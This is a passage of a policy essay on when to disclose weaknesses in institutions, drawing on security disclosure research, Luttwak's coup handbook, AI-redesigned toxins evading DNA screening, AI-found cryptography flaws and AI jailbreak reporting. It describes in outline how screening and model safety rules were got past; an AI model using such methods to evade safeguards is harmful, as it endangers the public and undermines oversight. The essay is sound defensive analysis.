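| Helps attackers a lot | Military: the exact input that makes a robot in service obey an unlawful order | Information sharing: an unnoticed gap in a constitution in force |

Secrecy works best against a first attack. Someone attacking a firewall can try thousands of times with almost no effort or risk and learn from each failure, so they soon discover whatever the owner has hidden. But a coup plotter who misjudges which regiments will stay loyal seldom gets a second attempt. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from a technology-policy centre at Princeton, summarises Swire's point that secrecy makes more sense where probing is impossible, expensive or pointless.

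Institutions fall somewhere in between. A coup is usually a single attempt, but a president can test the limits gradually, for instance by giving a mildly unlawful order and seeing whether the courts object. AI also lets anyone test a legal argument repeatedly, with little effort and without alerting anybody, though they can't learn from a model how a general or a supreme court will behave during a real attempt.

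Swire concluded that secrecy suits armies because commanders know who the defenders are and can order them to improve their defences. Publication does more good when there are many defenders, they cannot be warned without also informing attackers, and nobody can order them to act. A weakness that a rogue junior officer might use fits the military case, because the army can tell the right people and change its procedures. If the head of state is the likely attacker, the attacker controls the chain of command, and the defenders are judges, officials, journalists and voters, who are much more like the scattered users of a program.

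The computing slogan is also narrower than it sounds. Hall and colleagues grant that hiding how a system works makes an attacker's job harder, but they object to relying on it. They trace the idea to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Constitutions have to meet the same standard because anyone can read them. A limit on a president's power does not meet it if the limit holds only while nobody notices a gap in the text.

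### When should a government publish its own weak points?

*Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) examines when a government should release information that terrorists might use. Some information, such as technical data on a network, helps both sides search for weak points that neither has found yet. Releasing it speeds up both searches, so the outcome depends on who searches better. If the defenders find and fix weak points much faster, terrorists gain little by searching longer, because the weak points they could exploit keep getting fixed.

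One of their examples is a fingerprint system at the American border. Outside researchers used published performance data to show that terrorists on a watch list could get past the system by making their prints harder to read. They also found that scanning more fingers from people with poor prints would largely solve the problem, and the government began adopting a version of this. Terrorists could have used the same data before the fix, but the government's own managers had never considered this way of evading the system.

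Defenders of a constitution have only half of this advantage. Law faculties have far more people who can find a gap than any group of plotters, but finding a gap doesn't close it. The third-term gap in the American constitution was described in print in 1999, and defenders still haven't fixed it.

Publishing a weakness the government already knows about makes attackers more likely to learn of it, but may also improve the defence. Shapiro and Siegel favour publication when attackers probably know already and the defensive gain is large. For example, American power companies kept few spares for large custom-built transformers, although an attack could have left them waiting months for replacements. They began to take stockpiling seriously only after many articles had drawn attention to the problem. But if airport swabs missed a certain class of explosives, the government should keep quiet,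 because terrorists would need a lot of research to discover the gap.

The two authors also surveyed 186 American homeland security officials. Two-thirds said secrecy had increased since 2000, yet 60% thought the changes had left society no safer, or less safe. Just over half thought a political backlash very likely if they released information about a weakness and somebody then attacked it. The respondents were alumni of a single training centre and only 38% of those asked replied, but an incentive towards secrecy is plausible, because officials take the blame for weaknesses that leak and rarely for those that stay hidden and unrepaired.

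*Protecting Sensitive Information* takes the opposite view. It argues that scientists and officials release too much information that could help terrorists, and that they could hold back without new laws. That seems right for details that don't strengthen the case for fixing a vulnerability.

Shapiro and Siegel assume that the government "has society's best interests at heart", but admit that this isn't true of every official. If the person responsible for fixing a vulnerability also benefits from it, that person is both the government and the attacker in their model. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* adds that organisations also hide or reveal information to beat their competitors. A governing party has a similar motive because it wants to stay in office.

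### How true information can do harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011) for a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He listed types of hazard, several of which apply to institutions, but did not try to say how common the hazards are or whether the benefits of openness outweigh them.

| Hazard | What does the harm | Institutional example |
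|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details | The settings that disable a safeguard in a military system |
| Idea | A general idea, even without details | Two articles that together cancel a check on power |
| Attention | Pointing at something already public | A short list of the most useful gaps |
| Template | A model to copy | A leader who took over a court by lawful means |
| Norm | A change in what people expect of each other | Proof that a convention has no legal force |
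| Unveiling | Knowing who will gain | A forecast of which party a loophole favours |

Someone who finds a software flaw can often disclose it in general terms and withhold the technical details. Users learn that the program has a dangerous flaw, while attackers still have to write the exploit. Withholding details protects much less when the flaw is a gap in a constitution, because a competent lawyer who knows which two articles conflict can work out how to exploit it.

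Drawing attention to a weakness can help attackers even if it was already public, which weakens a common defence of publication. Attackers face a long list of possible methods, and an expert who picks out the best ones saves them time. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. But defenders don't know where to look either, so the same information can help them. Trying to suppress a discussion can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

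Norm hazards have no real equivalent in software, because a computer doesn't become less secure when people lose confidence in it. Many limits on power are conventions that politicians follow because they expect others to follow them and punish anyone who doesn't. An article showing that a president may lawfully ignore a convention could weaken that expectation, even if every word is true. But the article could also prompt a legislature to turn the convention into law. The result probably depends on whether the legislature can act.

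The unveiling hazard comes from Bostrom's observation that some agreements depend on people not knowing their future position. Such uncertainty helped pass the American electoral reform of 2022, so a finder who publishes a weakness with a forecast of which party will benefit may make the weakness harder to repair.

### Why social systems are harder to patch

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a program that wrote plausible text, and called its staged release an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security. Critics who wanted immediate publication also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers would build such programs anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, objected to both sides applying ideas from computer security to AI.

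One argument is that publication often helps defenders in software because patches tend to be quick to write, complete and easy to distribute, and because attackers may well find the flaw on their own. Other fields lack some or all of these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He wrote that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

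Social systems can be even harder to fix. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful, deeply ingrained, and impossible to change with a software update. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

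The article is about AI research, not constitutions. No single body can change a social habit for everyone, but a legislature that amends a constitution changes the rule for every official at once. Spreading that repair may even be easier than replacing locks, although getting enough people to agree on it is hard. The comparison with habits is much closer where the old safeguard was a soldier's conscience, because no amendment can restore that in a force of robots.

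### Who could use a published weakness?

Shevlane and Dafoe divide the question into factors. On the attackers' side, they ask whether attackers would have discovered the knowledge anyway or heard it from other attackers, whether they would read and understand the publication, how much else they would need, and whether they could turn advice meant for defenders into an attack.

They reject the common excuse that somebody else would soon have published the same thing. Every researcher could say this, so they think researchers should ask which rule they would want the whole field to follow.

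The answers differ a lot between the people who might try to seize power. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Factor | Head of state | AI company's chief executive | Junior officer | Outside group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would discover it alone | Often, with government lawyers and AI | Often inside the company; with strong AI, perhaps outside it too | Only in familiar procedures | Sometimes, with public texts and models |
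| Would hear it from other attackers | From advisers and friendly governments | From a few trusted colleagues | From fellow officers, at great risk | Easily, online |
| Would read and understand it | Yes, through staff | Yes, through staff | Perhaps | Often, with mistakes |
| What else is needed | Very little | Little inside the company; allies in the state outside it | Troops, or control of automated units | Almost everything |
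| Could turn defensive advice into attack | Yes, by removing the proposed safeguard first | Yes, by learning what inspectors look for | To some extent | Rarely |

Publication matters most to people who could use an idea but couldn't find it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of capability the "Goldilocks zone". The most capable attackers don't need the publication, and the least capable can't use it. The zone includes more capable attackers if only a few brilliant people could have made the discovery, and less capable ones if the publication includes a tool that anyone can run.

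Finding a software flaw and exploiting it take similar skills, so a single scale of capability describes attackers fairly well. With institutions, the two abilities often belong to different people. A law professor may find a constitutional gap but have no way to use it, while a president who could use it may never have read the clause. Publishing such a gap therefore gives the most help to attackers who hold high office but whose lawyers would not have found it themselves.

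Publication helps attackers most when they could exploit a weakness but would not find it on their own. A military officer might be in this position with a weakness in a command system, especially once a few people can direct many machines. An outside group usually could not exploit the weakness even if it knew about it. A chief executive with exclusive access to powerful AI may be able to find the weakness without help, in which case keeping it secret would not stop them.

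Publication can also give attackers respectability, which the framework doesn't cover. In 2020, Trump's lawyers seem to have wanted respectability from legal scholarship more than ideas.

To judge how much publication helps defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders would have had the knowledge anyway, whether they could apply it, how many more people would work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. The answers depend on whom the defenders are trying to stop.

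| Factor | Against a head of state | Against a chief executive | Against a junior officer | Against an outside group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders already know | Some scholars do; most officials and voters don't | Rarely, since company rules are private | Often, through military security | Often, through police and intelligence |
| Defenders can apply it | Courts and legislators can, if still independent | Directors and regulators can, with technical help | Commanders can | Security services can |
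| Extra people who would help | Many: opposition, press, lawyers | Employees, investors, regulators | Few outside the army | Few outside the government |
| A good solution exists | Sometimes, but it has to bind the person at the top | Usually, if the directors are independent | Usually, such as a second person's approval | Usually |
| Spreading it is easy | Often not | Yes, within one company | Yes, by order | Fairly, through existing agencies |

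Publication helps defenders most when the attacker is a head of state. Government lawyers could have written the article themselves, so the head of state gains little from it, but many of the people needed to resist would otherwise never hear of the problem. Publication helps least when the attacker is a junior officer, because the army can learn of the weakness privately and fix it by order.

### A worked illustration

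Publication raises the risk for a while in exchange for a faster repair. Let a be the yearly risk that someone exploits the weakness while it stays unpublished, and b the higher yearly risk once it is public. Let S be the number of years until the repair if the finder stays silent, and P the number of years from publication to repair. If the yearly risks are constant, publishing is safer when

b × P < a × S.

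The values a and b are rates, the expected number of exploitations per year, so b can be greater than one. If exploitations occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−a×S) under silence and 1 − e^(−b×P) after publication. The figures in the table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Illustration | a | S | b | P | a × S | b × P | Chance of exploitation, silent | Chance of exploitation, published |
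|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 26% | 14% |
| Institution, faster repair | 0.05 | 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 63% | 55% |
| Institution, no faster repair | 0.05 | 20 | 0.2 | 20 | 1 | 4 | 63% | 98% |
| Institution, AI triples a | 0.15 | 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 3 | 0.8 | 95% | 55% |

Publishing the software flaw makes the yearly risk ten times higher, but the patch arrives after 18 days instead of a year, which is about twenty times sooner. Publishing therefore roughly halves the total risk before the repair. It is worthwhile whenever it speeds up the repair by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk.

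The institution passes this test only narrowly, because publication makes the risk four times higher and the repair five times faster. If the repair took more than five years after publication instead of four, silence would have been safer. If publication doesn't speed up the repair at all, so that P is 20, it quadruples the expected number of exploitations. A finder should therefore have some reason to believe that publication will get the owner to act, such as a coming election, a sympathetic committee or a repair that has already been drafted.

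### What AI rediscovery changes

If AI systems make it easier for others to find the same weakness, a rises. In the last row of the table, a triples, and silence becomes much worse than publication. Publication is then safer as long as the repair takes less than 15 years after it. If a rises to b, secrecy gives no protection, and publication is worthwhile if it speeds up the repair even slightly.

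But AI may raise b too, by helping people exploit published weaknesses that they could not have used before. If it doubles both figures, the break-even point stays at five years and the institution is in twice as much danger whether or not the weakness is published. Rediscovery favours publication only if AI helps attackers find weaknesses more than it helps them exploit published ones. Nobody has measured either effect for institutions.

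The same arithmetic applies to private reports. If a private report to a willing owner cuts the repair time from 20 years to eight without raising the yearly risk, the total falls to 0.4, half the figure for publication. If the owner has a conflict of interest, the report might raise the yearly risk to 0.2 while the repair still takes 20 years, giving a total of 4. That is as bad as publication that doesn't speed up the repair, and the public also doesn't learn of the danger.

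For a slow-moving weakness, where a is 0.05, a 90-day embargo before publication adds only about 0.01 to the total. But the embargo is worth having only if someone can do something useful in those 90 days.

### What the model leaves out

The yearly risk that someone exploits a gap in a real institution isn't constant. At a rate of 0.2 a year, someone should have exploited the third-term gap about five times since 1999. Nobody has, because for most of that period no president seemed interested. The risk after publication can stay close to zero for decades and then jump when one person takes office. With the Electoral Count Act, the risk was concentrated in a single day every four years.

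The model also treats every exploitation as equally harmful. Publication may encourage more attempts while making each less likely to succeed, as in Thuringia, where the obstruction lasted two days. A surprise attack on an unprepared parliament could do far more damage. But a company can usually recover from a break-in, while a successful seizure of power may remove the people who would have made the repair. A 55% chance of that is still alarming, even if the alternative was 63%.

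S is often a guess too. When only the finder knows of a weakness, nobody is working on a repair, so the weakness may last until someone else finds it or a reform happens to remove it. Even if a repair follows publication, the overall danger may not fall. Shapiro and Siegel found that better protection at one site may send terrorists to another. Similarly, a leader who loses one loophole may look for the next.

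### A coup manual as a historical test

In 1968 Edward Luttwak published a handbook on coups, covering the conditions for one, its planning and its execution. It went through seven editions in English and nineteen in other languages. If publication mainly helps attackers, there should be some evidence that this book helped people carry out coups.

The best-known story concerns Mohamed Oufkir, Morocco's defence minister. On 16 August 1972 air force jets attacked the airliner carrying King Hassan II home from France. The king survived, and Oufkir was dead by the end of the day. In the preface to the revised edition of *Coup d'État*, Luttwak (2016) writes that searchers found a "heavily annotated and blood-splattered copy" of the book's French translation on the desk in Oufkir's study. He calls this the earliest use of the book for which there is firm evidence, but doesn't name a source. Oufkir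 reportedly died at Skhirat, where the king had a palace, so the blood is hard to explain unless the study was there too.

Even if the story is true, Oufkir hardly needed the book. He had been interior minister for seven years, and Africa Confidential reported that the king gave him full civil and military powers to restore order during an earlier coup attempt in July 1971. He therefore knew firsthand how a coup could fail, and was well above the Goldilocks zone. His plan also differed from the handbook's. Luttwak describes a coup as swift and preferably bloodless, and says that coups rarely succeed if the plotters use their guns much.

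Luttwak also writes that plotters used the book in two successive coups in the Philippines. He says this use is documented, but names neither the coups nor the documents. He adds that people have occasionally told him the book guided one coup or another. Some of this may well be right, but it doesn't show that any plotter learned something from the book that experienced officers didn't already know.

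The evidence that governments learned from Luttwak's book is no better. Luttwak says security officials from more than one country told him it had prompted precautions against coups, though he qualifies this with "to some degree". The publisher says, without that qualification, that the book inspired anti-coup precautions around the world. The main precaution Luttwak describes is to keep several armed forces and spy services that watch each other, but rulers had been setting up rival guards for centuries before the book was published in 1968.

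Luttwak's own example from South Korea shows defenders missing the lesson that competing security agencies help protect against coups. In October 1977, after American pressure for better coordination, the country merged three military security agencies into one. Two years later, after the president's assassination, the head of the merged agency, Chun Doo-hwan, used it to seize power. Luttwak thinks Chun could not have done so if the three agencies had still been competing.

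The number of coups doesn't settle the question either. Attempts were most frequent in the mid-1960s, before the handbook came out, so it is unlikely to have caused a great wave of coups. The counts can't rule out a smaller effect, because decolonisation, the Cold War and other factors influenced them at the same time.

In the handbook, the "defender" against an attacker can also be a dictatorship. Syria's ruling family, for example, had five competing spy services protecting its rule even before the civil war. By Luttwak's account, such precautions make armies fight badly because officers from different forces are afraid to talk to each other. He also says they cost so much that they can feed the unrest they are meant to contain. A democracy that split up its automated forces to prevent a coup would also lose some coordination.

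## What can be learned from fields where no single owner can repair the flaw?

People in several other fields use alternatives to publishing a weakness to everyone or keeping it secret. They tell a few recipients early, hold back certain details for years, or penalise those who stay silent, because each field lacks at least one of the six conditions that help disclosure work for software.

| Field | Who hears first | What stays private | For how long |
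|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Screening firms, DNA makers, some officials | At first everything, later only sensitive data and code | About a year before the first public report; some data indefinitely |
| Encryption, lattice results | Several cryptographers, the US government | Everything | Two weeks |
| Encryption, other discoveries | The US government, then allies | Which methods are weak, and why | Indefinitely so far |
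| British tax schemes | The tax authority | How the scheme works | Usually until the government acts |
| Anti-corruption reviews | The government under review and its peers | The whole report | Until that government agrees to publish |
| Organisations run by code | The developers | The flaw | Until they have a patch |
| AI models | The developer | Often everything | Often indefinitely |

### A gap in DNA screening

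Companies that make custom DNA check each order for sequences that could produce a toxin or part of a dangerous virus, mostly by using software to find similarities to known hazards. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested whether AI could get past this screening by using freely available tools to redesign the poison ricin on a computer. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, two large DNA makers ran thousands of the redesigned versions through their screening software, which didn't catch them.

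No single company was responsible for the whole problem, because several firms wrote screening software and dozens of DNA makers used it. Horvitz and Wittmann told the heads of the two DNA makers and a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. The Tech (2025) reports that the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council advised them against distributing their paper. Horvitz and Wittmann then put together a small team modelled on the emergency response teams used in computer security. The team reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to join.

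Wittmann said on Microsoft's research podcast that all the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two. The team then widened its tests from ricin to 72 toxins and viral proteins. Around July 2024, it presented the flaw and the repair together to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body that now has more than 40 members in ten countries.

Before the patches, some of the tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that after the patches, the tools detected an average of 97% of the versions most likely to work. That likelihood is a computer estimate, because the team made none of these proteins.

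The patches will probably become less effective over time. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that the latest patched tools worked well on the sequences current design software can produce. But they expect similarity-based checks to weaken as that software improves, and nobody yet has a working replacement that predicts what a sequence does.

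The consortium did much of what a single owner would have done. Its members compete for customers, but a disaster traced to one would hurt them all. But the consortium has no power over companies that never joined. GEN's *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* calls for a legal duty to screen in the United States, where many of the largest firms do so voluntarily. A similar group of parliaments or military suppliers could spread a repair quickly, but those that most needed it might not join.

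### Who may see the sensitive details

Deciding what to publish took far longer than the repair. Wittmann recalls that the team wrote its first paper within a month, then spent a year and a half to two years deciding what it could contain. Some of the experts the team consulted wanted full disclosure so that people could build on the work, while others feared it would help someone cause harm. When the team submitted *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) to *Science*, the reviewers asked for some of the details it had left out.

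The compromise sorted the sensitive material into three tiers. The first holds the redesigned sequences, the second adds a record of which ones the software had caught, and the third holds the computer code. Researchers apply for access to IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, giving their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee decides. Accepted applicants sign an agreement, while rejected applicants get the reasons and can object. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* adds that IBBIS can release material once the risk has fallen, and that another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running.

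For each item, the team asked how much publication would add to what an attacker could already do. A skilled person could rebuild most of the work from public tools, so the team withheld only what would save that person real effort. As a result, the *Science* paper includes much that the first public version, from December 2024, left out. Tessa Alexanian, a team member, said readers found the argument more convincing with the data included.

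Tiers like these suit test results from AI systems, though they would do little for a gap in a constitution, which has few details to withhold. If tests showed that an army's robots obeyed some unlawful orders, the public could learn that the fault exists and how common it is, approved experts could see how the tests worked, and only the people making the repair would see the exact orders.

### Two weeks of rumours about encryption

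Encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If someone discovers a quick method, there may be nothing to patch. Every product that relies on that problem has to switch to a different problem, and no single owner can make them all switch.

Ordinary disclosure still works when the method is only a proposal. In June 2026 Anthropic privately told the designers of HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, about an attack that one of its models had helped find, and it published the attack the following month. The designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after publication, according to Qtonic Quantum, an industry newsletter. They could act that fast because they had had weeks to check the attack and because HAWK was not yet a standard.

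Lattice cryptography was a harder case. Governments have chosen it to replace much of today's encryption, which a large quantum computer could break. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic shared new results about it with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of respected cryptographers. Anthropic published the results two weeks later, after also telling the US government, and the panel released its own assessment.

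The panel saw no practical danger. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the new attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation against the current standards than older attacks, which are already far from feasible. But the panel expected someone to improve the attack soon. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, to combine methods that rest on different mathematics, and to build systems that let them replace a method quickly. It also asked AI companies to report which systems their models had failed to break and how hard they had tried. Three days later, NIST (2026), the American agency that sets the standards, said it remained confident in them.

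In the two weeks before publication, people falsely claimed online that RSA, one of the most widely used forms of encryption, had been broken (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). The panel accidentally made things worse. Its new website listed eminent cryptographers and promised a statement, which people took as evidence of a catastrophe (Knodel, 2026, *How to Respond Not if but When*). A coordinator that appears only in an emergency reveals that there is one. If it published something every month, a new notice would attract less attention.

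### A warning that left out the flaw

On 2 December American officials announced that AI companies had told them of weaknesses in encryption already in use. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Yet the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to the new standards. Nobody said which methods were weak. Britain's cyber agency, which had learned of the discovery through classified channels, confirmed the next day that it was new, valid and separate from the lattice results, but gave no details (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

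On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). If both found the same weaknesses, one company rediscovered what the other had found within months. The companies had consulted the government on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they don't intend to publish their methods.

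The official advice still gave clues. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) compared it with the NSA's earlier recommendations and concluded within hours that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family of methods, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He may be wrong, since the NSA didn't say so in its guidance, and the government doesn't currently approve those methods for its most sensitive systems anyway. Advice precise enough to act on also shows attackers roughly where to look, as the public repair for Dirty Frag did.

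Partial disclosure had other drawbacks. *Prince* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell to a two-year low, though its price moves for many reasons. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the experts who could have explained the problem stayed quiet, and that upgrading computer systems in a panic is expensive. He wants officials to brief cryptographers and leave them free to talk. He also wants NIST to speak for the government instead of the NSA, whose spies may benefit from the weakness it is warning about.

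Officials could leave out the flaw because the repair already existed. NIST had published its first lattice standards in 2024. An executive order of June 2026 gave agencies until 2035 to finish the move, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Cryptography has no single owner and no quick repair, so it relies on a prepared replacement and a timetable of several years, and when someone finds a new weakness, officials only have to tell people to move faster.

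A parliament could prepare similarly by drafting, for example, a fallback procedure for appointing judges before anyone finds a particular way to block appointments. If someone later found one, the parliament's leaders could ask for a quick vote without explaining why, although the other members would certainly want to know the reason.

Another technique from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, transfers less well. It lets others check a claim without seeing the method behind it. Google supplied one in spring 2026 when it announced an improved way for a quantum computer to attack elliptic-curve signatures, and a contributor to the discussion *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026) called this the responsible way to disclose. Someone who finds a constitutional gap would also like to prove to a sceptical minister that it exists without revealing it, but the only way to prove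 it is to explain the legal argument, which reveals the gap.

### Tax advisers who must report their own loopholes

Tax law has a clear owner, the government, which is eager to fix loopholes because each one costs it money. But tax law lacks finders who are willing to report them. An accountant who discovers a loophole can sell it to clients, and it will last longer if the government doesn't hear of it.

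Since August 2004, British law has required the promoters of certain tax avoidance schemes to report them to the tax authority (now HMRC) within days of offering them to clients. HMRC gives each scheme a number, which clients enter on their tax returns. Officials therefore learn how a scheme works and who is using it, and can challenge it in court or ask Parliament to close the loophole.

By 2012 promoters had disclosed more than 2,000 schemes. The disclosures had contributed to about 90 changes in tax law, and the government estimated that those changes had closed off more than £12 billion of avoidance. That estimate depends on a guess about how many people would otherwise have used the schemes.

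Some repairs took effect almost at once. In February 2012, after Barclays had disclosed two schemes to HMRC, the Treasury announced laws to block them and backdated one to the previous December. It estimated that about £500 million in tax was at stake. Parliament still had to pass the legislation, but taxpayers knew from the announcement that the schemes wouldn't work. Backdating is controversial even in tax law. It would be useless against someone who had seized power, because that person could ignore or repeal the new law.

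In 2012 the National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, agreed that the reports had helped to close loopholes but found no evidence that people were using fewer schemes. HMRC had about 41,000 open cases at the time. Some promoters relied on lawyers' opinions that they didn't have to report. Since 2014 HMRC has been able to demand the disputed tax from people who use a reported scheme before their case is settled. This makes such schemes harder to sell, but it also gives dishonest promoters another reason to hide them.

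Lost revenue is enough to make HMRC act, so nobody has to threaten it with publication. Finders lack a similar incentive to report what they know, so the law requires them to. The same duty would be dangerous for weaknesses that benefit the government, because it would work much like China's 48-hour rule. It might suit suppliers, however. For example, a law could require any contractor that learns its military robots will ignore legal limits to tell both the defence department and the legislature.

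### Searching tax bills for gaps before they become law

In 2022 Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme proposed an AI system called Shelter Check to find tax loopholes. When Congress drafted a bill or the tax authority drafted a rule, the system would search for ways to avoid tax by combining the new text with existing law. The drafters could then change the wording before it took effect. The system could also search the laws already in force.

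The idea was well ahead of the technology at the time. In 2025 the three researchers tested whether AI models could check a known avoidance strategy, fill in a missing step, or devise a whole strategy from scratch. One model devised a strategy they considered entirely new. One success doesn't show that models could reliably screen a long bill, but it does mean that advisers could use the same models to search for loopholes too.

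Checking a draft law for gaps avoids most of the difficulties with disclosure, because nobody can exploit a gap before the law is passed. The check would work just as well on a bill about emergency powers or the command of an army, provided the government wasn't the only one running it. If only the government saw the results, it could leave in the gaps it liked, so the opposition should be able to run the same check on the same draft.

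Measuring success would be harder than in tax, where a program can calculate how much someone owes under two arrangements, and a large unexplained difference suggests a loophole. No comparable number measures how much power a clause gives a president, so someone would have to list the limits that the bill is supposed to preserve, such as a parliament's right to end an emergency, and ask the system to look for ways around each one.

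### Eighteen months to answer an anti-corruption report

The Group of States against Corruption (GRECO) has checked its members' defences against corruption since 1999. It is part of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. Experts from other member countries visit the country under review, interview officials and independent observers, and draft a report. The government comments on the draft, and representatives of all the members adopt a final version with recommendations. The report stays confidential until the government agrees to publish it, as most governments do.

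The government then has about 18 months to report what it has done. This is about six times Project Zero's 90-day deadline, and the government only has to report progress by then. GRECO judges whether the government has carried out each recommendation fully, partly or not at all. If too little has changed, GRECO asks for further reports and takes its complaints to more senior officials, up to the foreign minister.

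Confidentiality serves a different purpose here than in software. A corrupt politician would already know about many of the flaws GRECO finds, such as a missing rule about gifts to members of parliament. The private stage lets the government correct mistakes and prepare its reply, which probably makes it more willing to let the experts in.

Governments have generally carried out more of GRECO's recommendations about judges and prosecutors than of those about members of parliament. This is to be expected when the owner of a flaw has a conflict of interest, since legislators find it easier to write strict rules for other people. GRECO can't force governments to comply, so it relies on embarrassment, repeated visits, and the fact that the countries judging a government will later be judged themselves.

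Peer pressure has worked least well in the most dangerous cases. Belarus kept its reports confidential for years. In 2019 GRECO publicly declared the country non-compliant, the first time it had done so to any member, because Belarus had failed to address 20 of 24 recommendations. The declaration put little pressure on a government that controlled the parliament and most of the press.

GRECO also has an urgent procedure for reforms that could do serious damage before the next regular review. In December 2017 it opened an urgent review of Poland's changes to its courts, and it produced a report within about four months. That was fast for an international body, but the Polish government went ahead with the changes anyway.

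GRECO's method suits weaknesses that are already public and take years to fix. These weaknesses have no easy repair and often no owner willing to make one, so GRECO relies on scheduled follow-up by outsiders. The method would be a poor way to report a gap that someone could exploit next week.

### Organisations that keep their voting rules in code

Some online organisations keep their money and voting rules in programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Members vote with tokens that anyone can buy, and the program carries out whatever passes. A flaw in the voting rules is therefore a software flaw that developers can patch, and whoever finds it can earn a bounty by reporting it privately. Immunefi, a company that runs bounty programmes for these organisations, puts vote manipulation in its most serious category.

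Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency, was robbed through a flaw in its voting rules that nobody reported in time. The rules let a two-thirds majority pass an emergency proposal after only one day. As in the Weimar republic, this emergency power let one person bypass everyone else. On 17 April 2022, someone borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency for a few seconds, used it to get more than two-thirds of the votes, and passed a proposal that sent Beanstalk's funds to themselves. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept roughly $80 million.

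The weakness was already known. In October 2020 another group had used borrowed tokens to win a vote in MakerDAO, a large lending system, though not to steal anything. In response, MakerDAO lengthened the delay before a vote takes effect. Beanstalk started the following year and didn't protect itself against the same trick. Bounties reward people for finding new flaws, but nobody was responsible for checking whether each new organisation had fixed known ones.

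Beanstalk reopened in August 2022 with a different system, in which a small group of keyholders carried out the members' decisions. Many organisations run by member votes have made a similar choice because they have no owner who can act quietly. Members control the rules, and a public vote on a repair reveals the flaw before it is fixed. A few trusted people can instead pause the program or cancel a proposal first and explain later.

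People given emergency powers to stop an attack could abuse them, so some organisations make those powers temporary. In 2024, researchers warned that buying enough votes to take the treasury of ENS, an organisation that manages names on the Ethereum blockchain, might cost less than the treasury was worth. ENS members gave a small council the power to cancel malicious proposals, but limited it to two years to reduce the risk of abuse. National constitutions sometimes put similar time limits on emergency powers.

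People can also disagree about what counts as a flaw, even when the rules are written in code. In July 2024, a group of investors won a vote in Compound, another lending system, to move about $24 million of Compound's tokens into the group's own investment product. Opponents called it an attack, but the vote followed the existing rules. There was no bug to patch, so the two sides negotiated and reached a compromise within days.

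### AI models that nobody can fully repair

An AI model has an identifiable owner, the company that trained it, but the company often can't remove a flaw completely. Many flaws are jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. A company can usually block a particular jailbreak, for instance with a filter, but the model remains vulnerable to variations of it. Musser and colleagues expected owners to spend more effort on reducing the risk from such flaws than on removing them. They also warned that a fix for one version of a model may not work on another.

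Some companies treat this as a reason not to invite reports. Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong answer to jailbreaks because the repairs need long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, disagree because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Their argument is stronger, since even a partial fix makes an attacker's work harder. But a finder shouldn't assume a problem is gone because a company says it has fixed it.

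In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that make AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. The companies were much more willing to accept reports of familiar security problems, such as the theft of a model, than reports of jailbreaks. Only 27% of the policies that addressed jailbreaks counted them as a flaw worth reporting.

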